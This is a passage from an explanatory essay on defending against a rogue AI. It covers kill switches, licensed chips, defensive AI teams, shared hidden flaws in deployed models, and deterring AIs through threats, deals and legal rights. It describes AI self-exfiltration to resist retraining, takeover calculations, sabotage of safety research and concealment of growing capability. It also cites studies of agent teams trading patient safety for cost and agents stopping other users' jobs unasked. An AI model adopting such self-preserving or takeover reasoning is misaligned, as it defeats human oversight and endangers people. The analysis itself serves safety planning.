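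Some responses could be automatic. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when conditions become unsafe. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit breakers for accidents in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow. If a circuit breaker itself fails, it should disconnect the systems. He thinks a hostile AI usually calls for deliberate decisions, with harsher steps requiring approval from more senior officials. Automatically shutting down a whole country's electricity would be too dangerous because of the damage a false alarm could do, and a rogue AI might try to cause a false alarm.

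Leaders would find it easier to approve a shutdown that their country could survive. Suppose cutting off the networks for a month would kill a million people but reduce a real rogue AI's chance of killing a billion people by 10 percentage points, which would save 100 million lives on average. Leaders would then expect the shutdown to save more lives than it took if they thought there was more than a 1% chance that the threat was real. If it saved only a tenth as many lives, they would need to be more than 10% sure. Stocks of food and medicine that cut the deaths from the shutdown to 100,000 would lower that threshold back to 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Gruetzemacher gives priority to supplies of food, medicine and electricity, which would also help in other disasters.

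Redesigned chips could reduce the need to find every machine. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid licence. If licences expired every week, governments could cut off an AI running on stolen chips within a week by refusing to renew them, even if nobody knew where the chips were. The system would need protection against forged licences, and countries would have to ensure that all the most advanced chips used it. Older chips would still work without a licence.

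Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should similarly need regular authorisation from equipment that people control. He would also give every large power station a physical shutdown switch that nobody could override remotely, and require two people on site to restart the station.

Many of the same tools would also help stop AI development before anything went wrong. Barnett and Scher call for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI work on demand.

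Generous and colleagues recommend preparing dedicated teams, placing their equipment in advance, and studying rogue AI on a computer with no network connection. They point out that AI companies now train their models on public discussions of how to detect and stop a rogue AI, so a rogue AI could learn the plans for fighting it. Governments could keep the details of their plans secret, but people in many organisations and countries would have to know enough to carry them out.

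Governments have made uneven progress. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that a Californian bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both mention loss of control. In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a last-resort power to shut AI down, and the Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, 2026).

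That is true of an AI that has spread across the world, but it is a weak reason not to have the power to switch off one that hasn't. People would also need to know how to use that power. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI companies hold regular drills, which could reveal problems such as a missing telephone number or a forgotten generator before an emergency.

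## Defending with other AIs

The hunter programs that Vermeer considered would have one narrow job. Many people who are optimistic about defence expect large numbers of defensive AIs to play a broader role, finding software flaws before attackers do, watching for new pathogens and tracking down rogues. People associate this idea with the computer scientist Yann LeCun and often sum it up as "good AI" stopping "bad AI".

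The first argument for defending with other AIs is that they could have far more computing power than the rogue. An escaped AI has to steal or secretly rent every machine it uses, while everyone else can keep using theirs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If a rogue stole 1% of the total, everyone else would have 99 times as much. Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes about the number of AI copies favours humanity if most of those copies are loyal.

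But most of that hardware is busy with other work. If its owners use only 1% of their computing power for defence, they have about as much as the rogue until they divert more from serving customers. The defenders' advantage therefore depends partly on how quickly they can reassign their machines.

Defenders have other advantages. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* lists money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. A bank's own AI can read the bank's records, ask an engineer to unplug a machine and call the police. A rogue AI would have to do all this by deception. Defenders can also start work long before an attack.

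### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start in 2026 by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group, through Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after the model's announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that similarly capable models were available to everyone else. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can also build complete cyberattacks on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

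GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it, and its developer can't switch those copies off. Somebody could remove an open-weight model's safety training and leave it to act alone, so a rogue AI might be at least as capable as the best open-weight models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the newest measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops.

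The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for two slightly older open-weight models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

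A few months' lead helps only defenders who act on it. Suppose the best closed model finds a flaw today and an open-weight model could find it in 93 days. A hospital that installs the fix within 30 days is safe, but one that takes 120 days is exposed for 27. Publishing the fix can also shorten the lead, because attackers can use it to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

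All these figures compare models that the public can use. AI companies may have stronger unreleased models, which could extend the defenders' lead, but a rogue AI could also be one of those models. If the most capable AI in the world escaped, the defenders would have no lead in ability. They would have to rely on having more copies, more hardware and more help from people.

### Byrnes's doubts about good AIs

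Steven Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. He gives several reasons why good artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which can do nearly any mental task a person can, might lose to bad ones of similar ability.

Attackers have the advantage in some fields. Byrnes focuses on all-out attacks before society has strengthened its defences, especially an AI starting a full nuclear war. Even if a defensive AI were as clever as the attacker, it couldn't call back missiles that had already been launched.

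People may also not trust their own AIs enough to let them fight. Suppose a power company's AI detects an intruder at 3 a.m. and tries to disconnect half a city to keep the intruder out. The company can't be sure that its AI is right, or even loyal, so it has probably required the AI to wake a manager first, and the intruder can act during the delay. Good AIs also have only the computers and money that their owners provide, while a rogue AI can steal more.

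The hardest part for Byrnes's good AIs is that they may have to act before any attack. If nobody can stop a bad AGI once it is running, the good ones have to prevent people from building it. That means interfering with a company that has not yet hurt anyone, probably against the law and public opinion. Byrnes expects responsible people to be reluctant to use their AGIs so aggressively.

*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* makes a similar point about an AI that guards a house. The AI can't simply wait, because another AI could cut off the electricity or burn out its processor with a laser. To protect the house fully, it would have to monitor and control much more of the world, possibly all of it.

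This conclusion follows only if protection at the target doesn't work. A battery and a thick wall would deal with both of Thiessen's examples, and neither requires control over the neighbours. Project Glasswing also shows that defenders can use powerful AI without being aggressive, since finding a flaw in your own software harms nobody. Byrnes's argument is therefore more convincing for nuclear weapons than for hacking or disease, where protection at the target can work.

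Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He thinks only extreme options may remain:

- People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI.
- They could build friendly AGIs that are not "corrigible", meaning that people can't reliably correct them or switch them off, and let these fight the bad ones.
- After a disaster caused by an AGI, they could build an enormous system of defence against all AGIs.

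He thinks all three are unlikely. The first is prevention rather than defence. The second would remove the delay at the power company, because the AI would disconnect the city without waking anybody. But humans would have given up control to that AI, so if its designers had made a mistake about its goals, they could not fix it afterwards. The third needs a disaster that changes governments' minds but leaves them in charge.

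### What the law allows

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks having to obey the law could by itself put defensive AIs at a serious disadvantage. A defensive AI does what its owners want, and courts can punish its owners, so in practice it has to obey the law, whereas a rogue AI can ignore it. The Observatory also expects the public to object more strongly to lawbreaking by more powerful AIs.

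Suppose a defensive AI finds copies of a rogue AI on 1,000 machines. Within an hour, the owners of 900 agree to let the defensive AI in, and it removes those copies. The owners of the other 100 refuse or don't answer, and getting court orders takes three days. If the remaining copies double every day, there are 800 by the time the orders arrive. Some of the machines may be abroad, where the orders have no force.

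The Observatory suggests deciding in advance what kind of body a defensive AI belongs to. It could act for a private security company, the police, the army or the security services, each of which has different powers, or it could be a sovereign in its own right. A police AI might be allowed to enter a machine without the owner's consent if the AI running there was breaking the law. A sovereign AI might not answer to any government, and the Observatory says it might need its own democratic mandate. It would then be much like Byrnes's friendly AGI that nobody can switch off.

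Governments can reduce the legal disadvantage by changing the law before an emergency. A judge could approve searches in advance for a defined type of emergency, and countries could agree to recognise one another's orders. The Observatory warns that looser rules could be dangerous or make people's lives worse, and might be hard to pass while few voters worry about the risk from AI.

Breaking the law also has disadvantages for the rogue. Everyone it robs has a reason to report it, and it can't go to court when somebody cheats it. It has to keep its machines secret, while a legal defender can advertise for help. In the first weeks, when the rogue depends on people who could expose it, these disadvantages might outweigh the freedom it gains by ignoring the law.

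It would be harder to defend against an AI that gained power without breaking any law, for example by buying companies and making itself indispensable to governments. The Observatory points out that nobody would have the legal authority to stop it. Its owners might even approve, because some people think a society run by AI would be better than ours.

### A rogue that never stops growing

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that technical alignment has succeeded and AIs reliably follow orders. It expects more and more people to own AIs that can improve themselves, until somebody orders one to hide, improve itself and take over. The AI could set up factories that build more factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and use them to develop weapons until it had one that would win. A misaligned AI could do the same without being ordered to. Its opponents would probably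 expand their industry more slowly, because they would hesitate to cover the countryside in factories.

A simple calculation shows how much growth rates matter. Suppose the defenders start with *K* times the rogue's resources, the rogue's resources double every *a* months, and the defenders' double every *b* months. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the rogue catches up after log₂ *K* ÷ (1/*a* − 1/*b*) months. The table uses *K* = 1,000 and *b* = 9, which is how many months new AI computing capacity has been taking to double, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

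| Time the rogue takes to double its resources | Time until it catches up |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 months |
| 3 months | 3 years and 9 months |
| 6 months | 15 years |
| 9 months or more | Never |

If the rogue doubles every three months, giving the defenders ten times as much at the start delays it by only 15 months. The defenders need to use that time to find the rogue or to grow faster themselves.

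The usual reply is that defenders can build factories too. They might be reluctant at first, but probably not once they saw the threat. In the three-month case, if they discovered the rogue after two years, they would still have about 25 times its resources. The rogue would therefore have to stay hidden for years while it grew very large. Its factories would need electricity, raw materials and somewhere to release their heat, and loyal AIs could look for all three. Hiding would be easier in space, but the rogue would first have to get there.

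One reader objected that the essay contradicts itself. If the first side to attack wins, the reader argued, a cautious government with an early AI could strike first and stop anyone else from building one. If that is too difficult, attacking first doesn't guarantee victory. Another reader replied that such a strike could be possible but bloody, so cautious governments would keep putting it off. A third doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology.

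According to the essay, a few governments, each with its own superintelligence, could coexist for a while but not indefinitely. *Multipolar civilisation depends on maintaining an attacker's...* is more hopeful, arguing that many independent powers could be stable if defence were strong enough that attacking was against each one's interests. In both accounts, the outcome depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend, and neither has a way to measure this for weapons that don't exist yet.

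### How groups of AI agents behave today

The case for defensive AI has so far assumed that the defenders do their job. If only a superintelligence can stop a superintelligence, people have to trust defenders whose work they can't fully check. Anyone who knew how to make such a defender reliably loyal would also know much of what it takes to avoid creating the rogue. Making each defender loyal may not be enough either, because the defenders would work in large groups, and two studies from late 2026 found that groups of AI agents can do worse than a single agent.

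*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, because the 95% target required catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money.

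The teams usually chose less safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. We therefore can't learn much about how a team of copies will behave by testing a model alone, and more capable models don't reliably have smaller gaps.

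Much of the problem in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, as when people who see an accident each assume that someone else will call an ambulance. Each agent did its own part, but teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients, and fix it if they did notice. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

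Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, let it change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. A defensive team could copy this, but a rogue AI would then have the most to gain from deceiving or replacing the agent in charge of safety.

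In that study, all the agents had the same task. Defensive AIs would more often belong to different companies and governments. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a situation closer to this. It gave agents 77 scenarios in four settings where several users needed the same limited resource, such as a clinic's appointments. Either one agent acted for all the users or each user had a separate agent.

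In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. As groups grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents repeatedly stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

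Messages often arrived too late. When an agent placed a group order for food or travel, it had nearly always been sent the request that mattered, but it had received that request in time in only about half of cases or slightly more. The researchers then reran failed orders, requiring the agent to read its messages first. For Opus 5, this fixed 73% of them, compared with 46% when the orders were rerun without this requirement.

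Separate agents sometimes did better than a single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from about 70% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. But each setting needed a different remedy, and several required someone with the authority to impose them. If the AIs of rival governments had to share emergency computing power during an attack, they might have no agreed leader or even agreed rules.

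A rogue AI's copies could also have trouble cooperating, which would help the defenders. But copies that share one goal would avoid the conflicts between users in *Worse Together*, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did organise themselves. Neither study included an enemy trying to disrupt the group, so both probably understate how hard cooperation would be in a real conflict.

Agents can also fail together because they are too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that each had to choose a service, when no service could handle all nine. Each agent got a number to help it choose. In two models, groups whose agents all had the same number completed fewer requests than groups whose agents had different numbers. Across all groups, the agents chose each service about equally often in both cases,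 so studying agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem. A team of AI guards could fail in a similar way if they all read the same misleading report.

### One rogue copy, then a shared flaw

Suppose a country uses a million copies of one model to guard its hospitals, banks and power companies. A copy at one power company goes rogue. It has that company's passwords but nobody else's, so it tries to break into other organisations. Each of these is guarded by a loyal copy that has a 5% chance of noticing the attempt. The chance that at least one guard has noticed is 64% after 20 attempts and above 99% after 100.

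Even if all 100 attempts succeeded, the rogue would control only about 0.01% of the guarded organisations, and the defenders would very probably win. The loyal copies could cancel its passwords, warn everyone else about its methods and help people rebuild the affected machines. The rogue might still do serious harm first, for example by cutting off a city's electricity, so the company should require a person's approval for actions like that.

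Now suppose that all million copies share a hidden flaw, and some event makes them all turn on their operators at the same time. They don't need to coordinate, so there are no messages to intercept. They already have the passwords for every hospital, bank and power company. The chance that a loyal copy notices any given attempt falls from 5% to zero, because no loyal copies are left. People might not notice for some time either, since they rely on the same copies to tell them about attacks.

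The country could protect itself by using two different models, each guarding half of the organisations. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of containing such a flaw, and that the event which triggers it does happen. The result depends on how often the two models share the flaw:

| Defenders | Chance that all of them defect | Chance that half of them defect |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2% | 0% |
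| Two models with unrelated flaws | 0.04% | 3.9% |
| Two models, where a flaw in one means a 50% chance of a flaw in the other | 1% | 2% |

Using two models instead of one makes a complete defection less likely but a partial one more likely. After a partial defection, each side would have the same number of AIs, though the loyal side would also have people, legal authority and control of the power switches. With ten models, if one defected, the loyal copies would outnumber its copies nine to one. But only a few companies build the most capable models, and they use similar methods and data, so a country could buy ten models and still have several with the same flaw.

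It could also keep some protections that don't depend on any AI's loyalty, such as physical switches and a rule that several people must approve the most dangerous actions. It could install new versions on a few machines first, which would reveal flaws that appear in everyday work but not flaws triggered only by rare events. If a million copies behave well for a year, that is strong evidence that independent failures are rare. But it counts as at most one test of a flaw they all share, and as no test if the event that triggers the flaw never happened.

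## Deterring the AI itself

Even a country guarded by loyal AIs couldn't be sure of stopping a superintelligence, so people would be safer if the AI also had a reason not to attack. Suppose a power company threatens to delete its AI if the AI tries to take over the grid. The threat can work only if four things are true:

- The AI knows about the threat.
- It believes that the company can and will carry it out.
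- Deletion matters to it.
- It expects something better if it behaves. An AI that the company plans to delete next week anyway loses nothing by attacking.

### When an attack is worth the risk

A simple rule combines these conditions. Suppose the AI gives every outcome a value and chooses the action with the highest average value. It can attack and succeed, attack and fail, or leave people in peace. If its chance of success is *p*, attacking is worth *p* × success + (1 − *p*) × failure. This is more than peace is worth whenever *p* is greater than

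*p*\* = (peace − failure) ÷ (success − failure)

If success is worth 1, peace 0.3 and failure 0, then *p*\* is 0.3, and the AI attacks if it thinks it has more than a 30% chance of winning. Threats and offers change this threshold:

| Situation | Success | Peace | Failure | *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat or offer | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Humans threaten a harsher punishment | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.65 |
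| Humans offer a better peace | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Humans do both | 1 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.8 |
| The AI expects humans to shut it down anyway | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, any chance of success is worth taking for the AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect this to be the normal situation for a misaligned AI. Its owner will want to replace it with one whose goals are closer to the owner's, and the law allows this. Threatening legal penalties would add no deterrence, because the AI already expects the worst that humans can do to it.

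A punishment worse than shutdown could still deter such an AI. If failure were worth −1 and peace 0, *p*\* would be 0.5. But people would have to find a punishment that mattered more to the AI than its own shutdown, such as destroying whatever it was trying to protect, and be willing to carry it out.

Doubt about the threat also lowers the threshold. If the AI sees only a 50% chance that humans would carry out the harsher punishment, *p*\* falls from 0.65 to 0.53. It falls to 0.52 if the AI is sure they would carry it out but sees a 20% chance that they will punish it by mistake even if it behaves.

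### Why deterrence needs defence

Defence reduces the AI's chance of success, *p*, while deterrence raises the threshold, *p*\*, above which it attacks, so the two work together. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning and a threshold of 30%. If better defences cut its chance to 40%, it still attacks. It also attacks if a better peace raises the threshold to 45% but its chance stays at 50%. With both changes, its 40% chance is below the 45% threshold, so it holds back.

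Deterrence depends on the AI's own estimate of its chances of success, so a secret defence can't discourage an attack, though it may stop one. A convincing bluff may discourage an attack despite providing no actual defence.

Deterrence becomes very difficult once the AI is confident of winning. If it puts its chance of winning at 99% and values peace at 30% of victory, humans would have to threaten a punishment for losing that is about 69 times as bad as victory would be good, or offer a peace worth 99% of victory. So deterrence can't simply replace a failed defence, because it works best when the AI has good reason to fear losing.

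### Whether threats can move a rogue AI

Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful rogue AI. Deterrence relies on an opponent that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share the incentives that make deterrence work on people. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computers and electricity, even military force might have little effect on it.

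The point about copying and resources is the stronger part of this argument, because humans would struggle to destroy an AI with copies in fifty countries, and the AI would know that. The rest is weaker. An AI that can outplan a government can presumably understand a threat and weigh the consequences, and if it is self-preserving, as Generous and colleagues also describe it, it has something to lose.

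Copies also change what the AI has to lose. Suppose 1,000 copies all want to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If humans delete one, the other 999 will keep searching, so a threat against a single copy hardly matters. Humans would have to threaten all the copies, which is credible only if humans can find them all. If each copy cared about its own survival instead, threats against individual copies could work, and some copies might even betray the others to save themselves.

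Some evidence suggests that current models resist threats to themselves. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya describes a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus learned that its developer, Anthropic, was training it towards aims that conflicted with its own. In one version, it tried to copy its parameters out of the company's control 35 to 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training. Its written reasoning included concerns that training would alter its values. The result is better evidence of resistance to being changed than of fear of deletion, and the researchers had designed the situation to bring out such conflicts.

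In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that threats of destruction work only if the AI values its survival and humans keep a permanent advantage over it. She thinks current models meet the first condition but humans can't meet the second, because they can't reliably detect an AI that is only pretending to comply. Threats then give the AI a reason to hide its aims.

The decision rule supports her worry. An AI with a 10% chance of winning and a threshold of 30% would behave well until its chance passed 30%. Until then, people couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it was loyal or waiting. Deterrence could still give them years to improve their defences, but they might mistake the AI's good behaviour for loyalty and relax those defences.

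### When the two sides disagree about the odds

People who don't know what an AI wants can't tell which threats would matter to it. They may also disagree with it about who would win a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) studies these problems with a model that political scientists use to explain wars between countries.

Suppose humans and an AI are competing for a fixed stock of resources. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20% of the stock. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the stock to each side, so both would prefer an equal split. But if each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% from war. No split can give both sides that much, so they may fight even though both would be better off with a deal.

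Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely between humans and AIs. Test scores don't show who would win a war, neither side has fought such a war before, and each may bluff. Some people may refuse to believe an AI could resist at all. Measuring AI abilities better would help, but it could also show a strong AI that it would probably win.

### Patient AIs and AIs that are about to be replaced

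A far-sighted AI has more to gain from removing the risk of shutdown. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, modelled an AI that earns one unit of reward in each period until humans shut it down. It can take over at a one-off cost, after which nobody can shut it down. If γ is the value it puts on a reward one period away, compared with the same reward now, and *q* is the chance of shutdown in each period, the AI gains from a takeover that costs less than

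*C*\* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *q*))

The first term is the value of running forever after a takeover that takes one period, and the second is the value of continuing under human control. The table contains three of Saklakov's cases and a new one with a 0.1% risk of shutdown.

| Value of a reward one period away (γ) | Chance of shutdown in each period (*q*) | Most the AI would pay to take over |
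|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | It wouldn't take over even for free |

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, but it might fail and leave the AI with nothing. If the AI otherwise lost only the period it spent trying, the most patient AI in the table would need about a 51% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile at a 1% risk of shutdown per period, and a 92% chance at a 0.1% risk. Promising to shut an AI down less often could therefore deter it, but keeping that promise would make it harder to stop an AI that was misbehaving.

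A very impatient AI has little reason to seize permanent control. But threats of later punishment would also have little effect on it, so it might still do serious harm for an immediate reward.

An AI that its developer will soon replace has few good options if it is unlikely to take control itself. *Making deals with early schemers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this point about AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI could sabotage safety research or weaken the company's security to help a more capable successor take over, but the successor might have different goals and give it nothing in return.

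If a rogue AI expects nothing from peace, even a 1% chance of victory may be worth taking, and threatening it with shutdown won't help. But a small offer might work. If the AI values victory at 1 and failure at 0, it should prefer any peace it values above 0.01 to a 1% chance of victory.

### When the AI needs people

An AI that relied on people to run its power stations and factories would harm itself by killing them, so victory would be worth less to it. If victory over a ruined economy were worth 0.4 instead of 1, with peace at 0.3 and failure at 0, *p*\* would rise from 0.3 to 0.75. If victory were worth less than 0.3, the AI would prefer peace even if it were certain to win.

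Dependence has one clear advantage over a threat, since nobody has to carry it out. But it does more to protect people's lives than to protect their control over the future, and it ends once robots can do the necessary work, which a patient AI could help bring about. Suppose that over ten years the AI's chance of success rises from 20% to 60%, while robots raise the value of victory from 0.4 to 1. Its chance of success starts far below its threshold of 75% and ends far above its new threshold of 30%.

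Salib and Goldstein argue that people might remain useful even to an AI that was better than them at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer saves money by hiring the accountant, because she could earn $500 in the time it would take her to do the return. An AI might leave some jobs to people so that it could use its computing power for something more valuable.

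This would stop working if the AI had so much computing power that it didn't need to choose between tasks, or if the energy needed to keep people alive was worth more to the AI than their work.

In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein mention that people could make victory less valuable to the AI by building a "dead hand", a system that automatically destroys resources the AI wants if it takes over. To deter the AI, people would have to tell it about the system, which would give it a chance to disable the system before taking over. A false alarm could also trigger the system and destroy resources that people need.

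### Giving AIs legal rights

Salib and Goldstein's main proposal is to make peace more attractive. They begin with a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The numbers are only illustrations:

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | Each gets 1,000 | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AI holds back | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 | Each gets 3,000 |

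The AI and the humans each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. They therefore attack each other and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A legal right not to be deleted might not solve the problem. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer this arrangement to fighting, and the humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving the AI alone. If there were 5,000 to divide, the AI could get 1,500 and the humans 3,500, but if there were only 3,999, no division would satisfy both. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep respecting a right that cost them money.

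Salib and Goldstein instead recommend giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the agreement. Both sides gain from each trade, so humans have a reason to keep respecting these rights. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades give each side 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

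This calculation assumes that later trades are worth as much as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. Trade is worth more than attack only if the discount is less than 0.06% per trade. An AI that made thousands of trades a day could easily meet that condition, but one that made a few large trades a year might not.

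Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help build trust by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

Property would also give AIs the means to buy computing power, weapons and political influence. Suppose an AI would attack only if its chance of winning exceeded 30%, and trade raised that threshold to 60%. If its new wealth also raised its chance of winning from 20% to 70%, the rights would cause the attack they were meant to prevent. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous to people. They think rights, where they make any difference, are more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it. That is plausible for AIs of roughly human ability, which are their main concern, but they accept that an AI powerful enough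 to win while losing almost nothing would have little reason to cooperate.

Sekatskaya also favours cooperation, under what she calls a "Synthetic Social Contract" between humans and AIs. But if she is right that humans can't keep their advantage, the contract would hold only if the AI preferred it even when nobody could enforce it.

### Promises that an AI could believe

An offer deters an AI only if the AI believes humans will keep their word. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AIs can't easily judge this, because humans control so much of what AIs see. A company could show its AI a forged contract or erase its memory of the negotiations. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that AIs currently have no way to deal with humans who break an agreement.

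Redwood Research suggests setting up a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. A company would pay the AI by donating to the foundation, so the AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company. The trustees could spend the money on something the AI cared about, such as animal welfare, as long as it was legal and didn't endanger humanity.

People would also need to know whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. An AI could promise to stop sabotaging safety research and then continue in secret. Redwood Research would therefore hold back most of the payment until better tools could reveal what the AI had done. But a long delay gives the AI more reason to doubt it will be paid. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon. For example, a company could pay an AI as soon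 as engineers confirm a security flaw it reported.

Promises are even less reliable when one side is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning a war today but will have an 80% chance in two years, and that a war at either time would destroy 20% of the resources. Humans can expect 64% of the resources if they fight now. In two years, the AI could expect 64% from fighting, so it would reject any deal that left humans more than 36%. Humans are therefore tempted to attack first, which gives the AI a reason to hide how fast it is improving.

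For this reason, Goldstein recommends limiting how much AI abilities can improve. An off switch is hard to bargain over for a similar reason. An AI that accepts one gives up some of its power to resist later demands.

### What deals would cost

What an AI would accept in a deal depends on its goals and its chance of winning. An AI that wanted to protect one species of frog might accept a nature reserve. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible, and had a 60% chance of taking them all, would want more than 60% of them even if it fully trusted humans to keep the deal. If it thought there was only an 80% chance that they would, it would want more than 75%. With the same 80% trust but only a 1% chance of winning, it would accept about 1.25%.

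Offers are therefore most promising for early, weak AIs. *Dealmaking (AI)*, an overview of this research, lists among the usual assumptions that the AI lacks a decisive advantage and that its goals take few resources to satisfy.

Paying AIs could also encourage them to pretend to be dangerous. Redwood Research suggests paying only those that are actually hiding misaligned goals and can help, but a company would need a reliable way to identify them.

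Alexa Pan, a researcher at Redwood Research, told Transformer in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs don't need inner experiences for deals to work, as long as they respond to incentives. Inner experiences matter to whether the deals and threats are right, though. If AIs can suffer, threatening them with something worse than deletion could be cruel, and owning them might be wrong whatever they were paid. If they can't, people would be giving machines money that could have gone to other people.

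A deal with an AI could be worthwhile even if it produced only information. Redwood Research imagines a company that has no proof that its current AI is misaligned, so it builds a more capable successor, and the successor takes over. If the company had paid the first AI to demonstrate its misalignment, it might have had enough evidence to convince its leaders and the government not to release the successor.

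## Deterring the states and companies that would build it

Governments and companies are easier to threaten than an AI. Whoever makes the threat knows roughly what they value and where to find them, and they can't copy themselves onto machines abroad.

Deterring states and companies is a form of prevention, so it has to work before a rogue AI exists. Suppose one country threatens to wreck another's largest data centre if anyone uses it to build a superintelligence. If the threat works, nobody has to fight the AI, but if it fails and the AI spreads to fifty countries, wrecking the data centre destroys only one of many copies.

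### How MAIM would work

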